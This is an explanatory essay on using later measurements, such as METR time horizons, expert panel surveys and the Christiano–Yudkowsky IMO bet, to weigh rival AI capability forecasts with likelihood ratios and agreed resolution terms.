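# How to decide between rival forecasts of AI capabilities when later measurements arrive

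## What a later measurement can decide

A forecast of AI capabilities predicts what AI systems will be able to do and when. It might predict how long a programming job they will finish unaided by a given date, or the year they will take over writing software altogether. Investors and governments plan around such forecasts, which differ greatly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) contrasts two widely read pieces from 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described superhuman AI arriving within three years, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted that AI would spread slowly, as earlier technologies did.

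Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, that different definitions explain only some of this spread (language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it). People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. A later measurement can help to choose between two of these people's forecasts only if they gave its result different probabilities, however striking the result is.

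### Four kinds of forecast

A fitted trend is the simplest kind of forecast. The forecaster plots past measurements against their dates, draws a line through them and extends it. The best-known example comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. This trend tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure and reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human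 Work*.

A fitted trend depends on the tasks and software used to measure it. When METR (2026) revised both in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of 10 to a factor of 17.

A simulation model replaces the line with equations for what drives progress. A current example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It produces dates for milestones such as the "automated coder" (full automation of coding) and superintelligence, and it includes how AI systems help with AI research along the way. A model like this makes its assumptions explicit, but it has many. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with 8 in METR's own model.

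A forecaster using a panel asks many people and reports the spread of their answers. The people may be experts in the field or superforecasters, generalists with unusually good records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. Reporting only the median would hide this disagreement, which a later result can test.

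Finally, some forecasts are written as scenarios, which are stories with dates in them. *AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and passes from superhuman coding to superintelligence within months. A reader can check many of its details against events. It is much harder to say how much a miss on any one of them should count against the forecast, because *AI 2027* never claimed certainty about the whole path.

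These kinds of forecast overlap. *AI 2027* supported its scenario with simulation models that took METR's time horizons as an input. A new time horizon is therefore evidence about a trend, a model and a scenario at once, and if all three turn out right, they do not count as three independent successes.

### How far one result should move the odds

Bayes' rule is the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For two rival forecasts its handiest form uses odds:

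odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that one forecaster gave to the observed result, divided by the probability that the rival gave it.

Suppose forecaster A gave an event a 20% chance and forecaster B gave it 60%. If the event happens, the odds move towards B by 60 to 20, or 3 to 1. If it doesn't happen, the odds move towards A by 80 to 40, or 2 to 1, because A gave an 80% chance to its not happening and B gave 40%. The two factors need not match. The same calculation works for the panel's question about mathematics. A solution by 2040 would favour the hopeful quarter by 2.7 to 1, and no solution by then would favour the doubtful quarter by about 3.7 to 1.

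The result determines only the factor by which a reader's odds are multiplied, so the final odds also depend on the starting odds. Someone who thought both forecasters equally credible would now hold odds of 3 to 1 for B. Someone who had trusted A over B by 4 to 1 would still favour A, by 4 to 3. The two readers can still disagree about who is the better forecaster without either having misread the evidence.

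A factor of 3 is weak evidence. Even if B's 60% was exactly right, the event fails to happen four times in ten, and the reader then shifts toward the wrong forecast. It makes sense to agree beforehand on what odds would count as decisive, and 10 to 1 is a reasonable threshold. Two events like the one above, both in B's favour, give odds of 9 to 1, which is just short of that, and a third raises them to 27 to 1.

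That multiplication is valid only if each result adds information beyond the earlier ones. METR (2026) notes that its 50% and 80% time horizons are not fully independent estimates, because both come from one fitted curve with two parameters. Correct forecasts of both therefore don't count as two independent successes.

Many measurements yield a number rather than a yes or no. Forecasters then need to give a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible result. The likelihood ratio compares the probabilities they gave to the measured value, so it can't be calculated from best guesses alone. Formal scores extend this idea to series of forecasts.

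### What a time horizon is

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI system can work by itself. METR builds it in four steps. The figures below come from Nguyen and Fithian's description of the task suite (the fixed collection of test tasks) that METR introduced in January 2026.

1. **Time people on the tasks.** The suite has 228 tasks in software engineering and related fields. Skilled professionals attempt them, typically about four attempts to a task, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks METR could not get valid timings and used an expert's value.
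2. **Run the AI system on the same tasks.** METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives six independent runs per task; Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight. A program marks most runs as success or failure, and people review the runs where the system may have cheated.
3. **Fit a curve.** For each system METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With *p* for the probability of success and *t* for human time, it is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*. A larger α means a more able system. β is the price of each doubling in task length.
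4. **Read off the crossing.** At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes 80%. It is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β), so once the 50% horizon is known, the slope alone fixes the 80% one.

METR then plots each system's horizon against its release date. The fitting does not use these dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so the exponential growth on the chart is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

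A system with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are closer to what a new hire or a freelancer would need than to what an employee who knows the project well would need.

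In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that holds up, later measurements can settle a disagreement about the pace of growth more reliably than one about whether a given system has reached a time horizon of, say, 40 hours.

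The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It also uses item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the difference is that Epoch does not tie ability to an outside quantity such as human time. This lets Epoch combine many benchmarks into a single score per model, but the score has no everyday meaning. The scale's zero point and unit size are set by convention, so it is meaningless to say that one model has twice the ECI of another. Growth rates can still be compared, for example by saying that the ECI is rising twice as fast as last year, because changing the unit alters both rates by the same factor.

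### Why forecasts that fit the same past can part

Suppose one forecast of the time horizon is an exponential, *E*, that keeps doubling for ever, and another is an S-curve that levels off at a limit *K* and whose height at each moment is *E* / (1 + *E*/*K*). If *K* is 1,000 hours, the S-curve is at 9.9 hours when the exponential is at 10. If the exponential doubles every four months, it reaches 1,000 hours a little over two years later. The S-curve is then at only 500 hours and has less than one doubling left.

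No existing measurement could have detected the early gap of 1%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR says it does not fit an S-curve to its own data because, with only the left side of the curve to go on, tiny differences in the data produce very different limits. So a good exponential fit is weak evidence against a limit far above the present values.

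Forecasters can also disagree because they trust different periods of the same record. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach 3.3 times today's level in one year and roughly 11 times in two. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 10 times today's level in one year and roughly 100 times in two.

A simulation model's forecast may depend heavily on a parameter that past data barely constrain. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. METR's research note estimates that changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note calls the model far too sensitive to this parameter, which seems right. Because the parameter affects the forecast so much and its effect must show up in the pace of doubling, later measurements of that pace are worth waiting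 for.

### Predicting better and being right about causes

A result can show that one forecaster predicted better without showing whose account of AI progress is right. Suppose two people both predicted in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would soon improve its models twice as fast. One based this on the company's AI doing more of the research, and the other on a large new stock of training data.

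In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both of our forecasters did well. If they gave that figure the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the measurement doesn't help decide which of them is right about the causes.

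METR investigated the causes of the speed-up and ruled out faster growth in training compute. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that, in METR's view, new data, hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted, and that METR's best guess attributes about 80% of it to AI. METR is right to consider duration, because a stock of data runs out, while help from AI should grow as the AI improves. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the 80% estimate, so outsiders have much better grounds for believing that the speed-up happened than for believing that AI caused most of it.

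A forecaster can also have the mechanism right and the date badly wrong. When the AI Futures Project replaced the models behind *AI 2027*, it moved the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it now expected less help from AI before that point. It still expected AI to speed up AI research, but by less. A missed date would therefore count heavily against the old forecast but only lightly against the mechanism.

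A later score may also lack construct validity, the degree to which it reflects the ability it is taken to stand for. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. The rise from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a factor of ten. Someone could have predicted both multipliers perfectly and still misjudged how much ability had grown. The same concern applies outside the test suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November update useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from workplace data that the benchmark horizons overstate what AI systems can do.

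### The order of the steps

A fair comparison starts with both forecasts written down as probabilities for the same result, along with resolution criteria, which are the rules that fix which result, from which source and on which date, will settle the matter. The next step is to choose a quantity and a date for which those probabilities differ enough that a plausible result could favour one forecast by 10 to 1. When the result arrives, the first thing to check is the test itself. Its tasks or harness (the software around a model during a test) may have changed, or the best systems may have reached its ceiling, above which it can no longer tell them apart. The second is the sample, including which tasks, models and dates went into it and whether the result was out-of-sample, meaning that it was unavailable to either forecaster when the forecast was made. The scores are computed after these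 checks, and the discussion of what the difference between them means comes last. This order matters because someone who starts from the results and then picks a measurement can usually find one that favours the forecaster they already believed.

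## Stating the forecasts so that one result can test them

Forecasts seldom come in a form that one result can test. One forecaster gives a year for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), another gives a doubling time and a third writes a story. To turn these into probabilities for the same result, an evaluator specifies the version of each forecast and names a quantity with its source and date. The evaluator then works out what each forecast implies for that quantity, adds the uncertainty of the measurement and lists the conditions.

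### Fixing the version

Forecasters revise their work, often for good reasons. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* a tentative plan to update the AI Futures Project's dates every quarter. By August the group had also changed its model (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). "The AI Futures forecast" could therefore mean any of several versions, and anyone who wants to test it should save a dated copy of one. The rival forecast should have about the same date, since a forecaster who writes a year later has seen another year of evidence.

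A difference of a few days in when a forecast was made can determine whether a result is a fair test of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey of its expert panel that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered after that could already have seen the new record, so a fair test of the panel on this question would use only the answers from before 8 May.

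### Naming the quantity, the source and the date

The same survey included a question about AGI, but its definition needs fixing because the main text and a footnote differ. The main text defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The footnote requires a commercial system to outperform the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. A system at the level of the 95th percentile could therefore meet only the first definition, while one that outperforms the top humans but exceeds the cost limit could meet only the second. The question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, so strictly speaking the panel forecast its own future opinion,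 not whether a system would meet either definition.

An earlier question to the same panel caused confusion by asking what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as if they were probabilities. Suppose a panelist is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate". That panelist sees no chance of "rapid" winning the vote, but a reader could mistake the answer for a 30% chance of rapid progress. The institute reworded its report, according to a note under its *Introducing LEAP*.

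Informal bets often leave gaps between the two winning results. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, an online essay, proposes a bet on the yearly revenue per H100, a widely used AI chip. The people who expect AGI soon win if it exceeds $100,000 by the end of 2027, and the sceptics win if it stays close to $10,000, but neither side wins if it is $40,000. The wording was also unclear enough that one reader had to ask whether the $10,000 was an average over all AI chips or the earnings of one additional chip. Another of the essay's bets counts spending on AI hardware as still exponential only if it doubles within a year, so someone who bet on exponential growth would lose if spending grew by a steady 80% a year, which is also exponential.

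### Working out what each forecast implies

Take two forecasters who both extrapolate the time horizon. A expects it to double every seven months and B every 3.6 months. The institute's question about the end of 2026 gives them a common quantity. From the opening of the survey to the end of the year is 8.4 months, so, if the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one:

- A's trend implies 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours
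- B's trend implies 1.5 × 2^(8.4/3.6), or about 7.6 hours

A's figure happens to match the expert median, but both figures depend on the starting date. A trend in METR's data runs from the release of the record-holding model, which may be well before the day a survey opens. If that model had come out two months earlier, the same doubling times would give 4.2 and 11 hours. A and B should agree on the starting value and its date, or they may end up arguing about the starting point instead of testing the growth rate.

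Sometimes the derivation shows that rival forecasts predict the same result, so that result can't test them. *Five Hinge‑Questions* proposes that if training runs of equal size take a quarter of the time they took 18 months earlier, software alone is speeding up AI. A commenter replied that larger clusters of chips would produce the same result. Someone who doubts that software alone is speeding up AI could then expect the shorter training times just as confidently, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

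### Adding the uncertainty of the measurement

A and B have so far given only central figures. Suppose each is 95% sure that the true value will lie within a factor of two of his own figure. On a scale of doublings that is a standard deviation σ of about 0.5, and the two figures are a distance *d* of 1.13 doublings apart. If both distributions are bell-shaped on this scale and the result lands exactly on B's figure, then

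likelihood ratio = exp(*d*² / 2σ²)

which comes to 13 to 1 for B. That would be decisive, if METR could measure the horizon without error.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings if it is a 95% interval. The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard deviation becomes √(0.5² + 0.95²), or 1.07 doublings, and the same result then favours B by less than 2 to 1. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because part of METR's error shifts all models alike and cancels when both forecasts start from an earlier value on the same scale. Still, one measurement might barely separate the two forecasts, even though they differ by more than a factor of two for the end of the year.

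To compare their forecasts with the result, forecasters must therefore predict what METR will publish, allowing for its measurement errors. A forecaster who ignores those errors will look overconfident when the measurement is at fault.

### How a condition changes the number

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, with a median of 2050. The second number is easy to quote without the first. To remove the condition, multiply:

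P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The survey's conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 become 20% and 60% without the condition. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures passes 50% in about 2057 or 2058. A rival who gives even odds of AGI by 2050, with no conditions, is more optimistic than the panel, although a list of forecasts might show both as "2050".

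This multiplication is exact for one person but only approximate for a panel's medians, because the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Suppose three experts give 50%, 80% and 90% for AGI before 2100, and 50%, 20% and 90% for AGI by 2050 if it comes at all. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the experts' individual products are 25%, 16% and 81%, with a median of 25%. The size of the error depends on how much the panel's members disagree, and they disagree a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. If the individual answers are available, the right method is to multiply each expert's two answers first and then take the median of the products.

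Conditions are useful when the forecaster states them deliberately. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would be affected, if certain hypothetical events happened. Conditional questions like these separate disagreement about whether AI will automate AI research from disagreement about what would follow if it did. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a forecast is more useful to a government when it shows how the outlook changes under different investment or diplomatic choices. The drawback is that later measurements can test only the forecasts whose conditions are met.

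### When companies hold back

Some forecasts assume that AI companies will go as fast as they technically can. After the laboratory pauses and withheld releases of 2026, whether a missed prediction counts against such a forecast can depend on that assumption.

Counting a hit after a pause because it came despite the delay, but voiding a miss, favours the forecaster who expects fast progress. Suppose he gives a milestone a 60% chance in a year without a pause and his rival gives it 20%. If the milestone arrives, the result favours him 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the result should favour his rival 2 to 1, but under this rule any pause voids that result. The two should either void hits as well as misses after a pause or, better, also give probabilities for a year with a pause.

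Suppose the fast forecaster gives a 30% chance of a pause, and a 30% chance of the milestone if there is a pause. The slow forecaster gives 50% and 10%. If a pause comes and the milestone doesn't, the fast forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, and the slow forecaster gave it 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. The odds move towards the slow forecaster by about 2 to 1. If the milestone arrives despite the pause, the probabilities are 9% and 5%, and the odds move towards the fast forecaster by 1.8 to 1. Scoring the forecasts this way uses every outcome and gives credit for foreseeing the pause. *Five Hinge‑Questions* contains a bet on such a pause, which asks whether one of the top three laboratories will publicly delay a frontier model by six months or more for safety reasons by January 2028.

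Short pauses matter little. With a doubling time of four months, losing two weeks lowers the expected horizon by about 8%, far less than the measurement error, while losing six months lowers it by a factor of 2.8. A sensible clause sets a minimum length for a pause and specifies the evidence required, such as a dated announcement from the company. Otherwise, a delay caused by ordinary technical trouble can be mistaken for a deliberate pause.

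A finished model that a company withholds from the public is still part of the frontier. The institute's AGI question requires a commercially available system, so a withheld model wouldn't qualify, however capable it was. But it should count towards a forecast of what AI can do, provided that an agreed source has tested it. If nobody outside the company has tested it, the best published result is only a lower bound on the frontier. A high enough result can still prove the forecaster who expected faster progress right, but a low one is weak evidence against him unless the parties had agreed to count only public systems.

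### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about whether AI progress would be gradual. Christiano expected steady gains wherever many people were working on a problem. Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict and sudden jumps were more likely than Christiano did. They had trouble finding a near-term event they clearly disagreed about, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. It has six problems, worth seven points each, split across two sessions of four and a half hours.

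In February 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, restated their predictions for the contests of 2022 to 2025. There were two:

- **Gold medal.** An AI built before one of these contests is able to win gold in it, within the time limits. Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and when he didn't raise the figure, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.
- **Hardest problem.** An AI solves the hardest problem under the same conditions. Christiano gave this 4% and Yudkowsky gave no number. The hardest problem meant number 6, or number 3 if number 6 was geometry, or if number 3 was combinatorics (roughly, problems about counting and arranging) and number 6 was algebra.

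Christiano also set in advance how much credit each result would give, measured in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because his probability of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Yudkowsky would gain nothing from a silver or bronze medal, since Christiano thought those much more likely and Yudkowsky had made no prediction about them.

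He also wrote down how a gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. He added that a gold would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. The bet was therefore a poor test, from the start, of a large part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

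The wording still left unclear when the AI had to exist. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano had spoken of an AI built before the contest. Traders in a Manifold prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, argued over whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems. Shortly before the 2025 contest, with the market at 45%, Christiano posted detailed rules. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025, with its software written and its settings chosen. It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one, but only complete solutions counted. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

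Days later, OpenAI and Google announced results. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI's experimental model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google's model had the same score, 35 points out of 42, which was just enough for gold. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it, according to a comment under his post.

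How much Yudkowsky gained depends on which version of the prediction one scores.

| Prediction | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Happened? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, by an AI built before the contest | 8% | 16% | Yes | Yudkowsky, 1 bit (2 to 1) |
| Gold by the end of 2025, Christiano's early figure | 4% | 16% | Yes | Yudkowsky, 2 bits (4 to 1) |
| Gold, with attempts at the 2025 problems allowed until the end of the year | 10% | 16% | Yes | Yudkowsky, 0.7 bits (1.6 to 1) |
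| Hardest problem | 4% | 10% (invented) | No | Christiano, 0.1 bits (1.07 to 1) |

Christiano gave the 4% as an upper limit, before he had looked at past problems and medal thresholds. In 2025 he said he would probably have given 10% for the longer deadline, which is the figure in the third row. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for the last row, so the one shown is made up, but any figure above 4% would have lost him credit on the hardest problem, even though the same contest earned him credit on the medal. Problem 6 was combinatorics that year, so neither exception in Christiano's definition applied.

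The two predictions had different outcomes because a gold medal doesn't require solving the hardest problem. In the 2022 discussion, a former jury member of another elite contest had warned that a specialised program might win gold in a lucky year without being able to solve that problem. The AI systems of 2025 were general language models, but luck did play a part. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. On that account, the contest had no problem of a difficulty that could have revealed new ability. Yudkowsky keeps his bit because the bet was on the medal, but the medal was weak evidence about how fast AI mathematics had improved that summer.

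Even on the medal, one bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of two, is far from decisive. Christiano gave a gold an 8% chance, so Yudkowsky would have needed to say at least 80% for a gold to favour him by 10 to 1. Another reader of the 2022 post thought even a factor of two was too generous, because neither man had spent much time on the question, and proposed about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. When two forecasts are quick guesses, the likelihood ratio between them tests the guesses more than the views behind them.

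In 2024, the year before the gold, Google DeepMind's AI solved four of the six problems, enough for silver, but Willison quotes the company as saying that it took up to three days on some of them. Solutions that took that long would not have counted under the time limit in the rules Christiano posted in 2025.

The choice of source can reverse the outcome. The market in Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* was on whether any AI would win gold by the end of 2025, but its sources were two outside prize competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO. Its "yes" shares last traded at a tenth of a cent. This price, though not a ruling, means traders were almost certain of a "no" on an event that Christiano had conceded.

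### Agreeing on the excuses beforehand

A forecast yields a testable number only when combined with other assumptions, for example that chip supplies hold up or that somebody seriously attempts the task. Philosophers of science call these auxiliary assumptions. When the number turns out wrong, the forecaster can blame one of them, and may be right, but outsiders can't tell a genuine exception from one invented to save the forecast.

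Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) ran into this problem shortly before their bet. EfficientZero, a new AI system, had learned to play Atari video games from very little practice. Yudkowsky suggested that such a leap, if real, contradicted Christiano's view, and that Christiano would have to "defy or excuse" it. Christiano answered that few people had been working on that problem, so a jump there was not very surprising. Yudkowsky replied that steady progress in other fields with little money should then not count in Christiano's favour either. This seems right, because an exception that removes the misses in a class of cases must also remove the hits. Christiano's exception followed from his theory, but nobody had said beforehand how many people must be working on a problem before a jump would count against it. He said he would rather make predictions in advance.

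An excuse that the forecasters did not agree on beforehand does not change how far a result shifts the odds between them. Suppose one forecaster gave an event an 80% chance, a rival gave it 40%, and a chip shortage prevented it. The first forecaster had given a 20% chance to failure from all causes, including shortages, and the rival had given it 60%. The failure therefore shifts the odds towards the rival by 3 to 1, whatever its cause. Both could have allowed for shortages by making their forecasts conditional on there being none.

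Psychologists have a procedure for getting opponents to do this. In adversarial collaboration, which Daniel Kahneman championed, two researchers who disagree design a test together, usually with a neutral arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) is an early example. Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about why people often judge a combination of two things to be likelier than one of them alone, and Barbara Mellers arbitrated. Under the protocol they suggested, each side names results that would change its mind and explains in advance how it would interpret a result it didn't expect. The arbiter keeps a record so that nobody can misremember later. After three experiments, Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the findings differently, but they were working from the same data. The Forecasting Research Institute has since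 used the method to study why forecasters disagree about AI risk.

Preregistration needs only one party. Researchers put their hypothesis and planned analysis in a dated public record before they see the data, which keeps them from choosing the analysis that suits the result. A forecaster can do the same with a forecast and a list of what each outcome would mean. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* did this informally before the 2025 contest, separating results that would merely cause excitement from results that would reveal something new. This makes Epoch's unenthusiastic verdict in August more credible. But preregistration doesn't commit a rival forecaster to the test, and when two forecasts are being compared, that agreement prevents most later disputes.

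### A template of terms

In the example, two forecasters, A and B, disagree about the growth of METR's time horizon. Real forecasters would replace the entries with their own.

| Term | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | A's forecast of 1 March 2027 and B's of 10 March 2027. Both parties hold copies. A later revision is a new forecast. |
| Quantity | The longest 80% time horizon of any AI system, in hours. |
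| Source | METR's published table. If METR stops publishing it, the comparison is void unless both parties accept a substitute within a month. |
| Dates | The system exists by 31 December 2027, and METR publishes the result by 31 March 2028. |
| Systems that count | Public and unreleased systems, if METR tested them. A company's own figures don't count. |
| Starting point | The record on 1 March 2027 and the release date of the model that holds it. |
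| Probabilities | Each party gives a full predictive distribution for the published figure, including METR's measurement error. |
| Lower bounds | If METR publishes only "at least *x* hours", the parties compare the probabilities they gave to values of *x* or more. |
| Changed test | If METR changes its tasks or scoring, the parties use its figure on the old scale. If there is none, the arbiter decides whether the two scales are close enough. |
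| Pauses | A pause counts if a leading company announces that it has stopped training its best models for at least three months. Each party gives a probability for such a pause, and a second distribution for the case that it happens. |
| Accepted excuses | War or an export ban that halves the supply of AI chips makes the comparison void, for hits and misses alike. No other excuse counts. |
| Credit | The likelihood ratio at the published figure. At 10 to 1 or more, both parties call the result decisive. |
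| Consequences | Each party writes down which wider beliefs would change after each result, by how much, and which would not. |
| Arbiter | A person whom both parties name now, and who decides anything the terms leave open. |

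## Choosing the quantity and date on which the forecasts differ

Two forecasters can complete every line of that template and still learn little if they choose a quantity on which they barely disagree or a date too early for the disagreement to show. Before any result exists, but once each has given a predictive distribution, they can use simple arithmetic to work out how much evidence a measurement will probably provide.

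### How much evidence to expect

The arithmetic starts by assuming that one of the forecasts is right. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that this forecast gives to a result *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the rival gives it. The likelihood ratio at *x* is then *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Averaging its logarithm over all possible results, each weighted by *p*(*x*), gives

expected log likelihood ratio = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

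Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two forecasts are identical and positive otherwise. The formula uses logarithms because the likelihood ratios of independent results multiply, so their logarithms add. "Expected evidence of 10 to 1" will mean that the divergence equals ln 10, or about 2.3.

Questions with a dramatic possible answer often do badly on this measure. For example, A might give a 20% chance of a yes to an ordinary question and B 60%, while for a dramatic question A gives 1% and B 10%. A yes would favour B by 10 to 1 on the dramatic question and by 3 to 1 on the ordinary one. But even if B is right, the dramatic question has only a 10% chance of a yes, and a no slightly favours A. The expected evidence for B, if B is right, is therefore 1.2 to 1 from the dramatic question and 1.5 to 1 from the ordinary one. At those rates, it takes about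 six independent ordinary questions to reach 10 to 1, and about sixteen dramatic ones.

The expected evidence also depends on which forecast is right, so it's worth calculating it both ways. Suppose forecasters A and B both expect a time horizon of ten hours, but A's standard deviation is half a doubling and B's is two doublings. If A is right, one measurement gives expected evidence of about 2.5 to 1 in A's favor. If B is right, it gives about 450 to 1 in B's favor, because many of the results that B considers likely are ones to which A gave almost no probability. A measurement can therefore help decide between two forecasts even when their best guesses are the same.

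### Four months against seven

If A expects the time horizon to double every seven months and B every four, starting from the same value today, the gap *d* between their trends grows by 1/4 − 1/7, or 3/28 of a doubling, each month. If both forecast distributions are normal on the scale of doublings and have the same standard deviation σ, the expected log likelihood ratio in favor of the correct forecaster is *d*²/(2σ²), whichever forecaster that is. It reaches ln 10, equivalent to 10 to 1, when the gap is 2.15σ.

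In the earlier example, METR's error and the forecasters' own uncertainty together gave a σ of about one doubling. The wait is then about 20 months, or about 10 if σ is half as large.

| Months from the start | Gap, in doublings | Expected evidence, σ = 1 doubling | Expected evidence, σ = ½ doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.8 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 15 | 1.61 | 3.6 to 1 | 175 to 1 |
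| 20 | 2.14 | 10 to 1 | nearly 10,000 to 1 |

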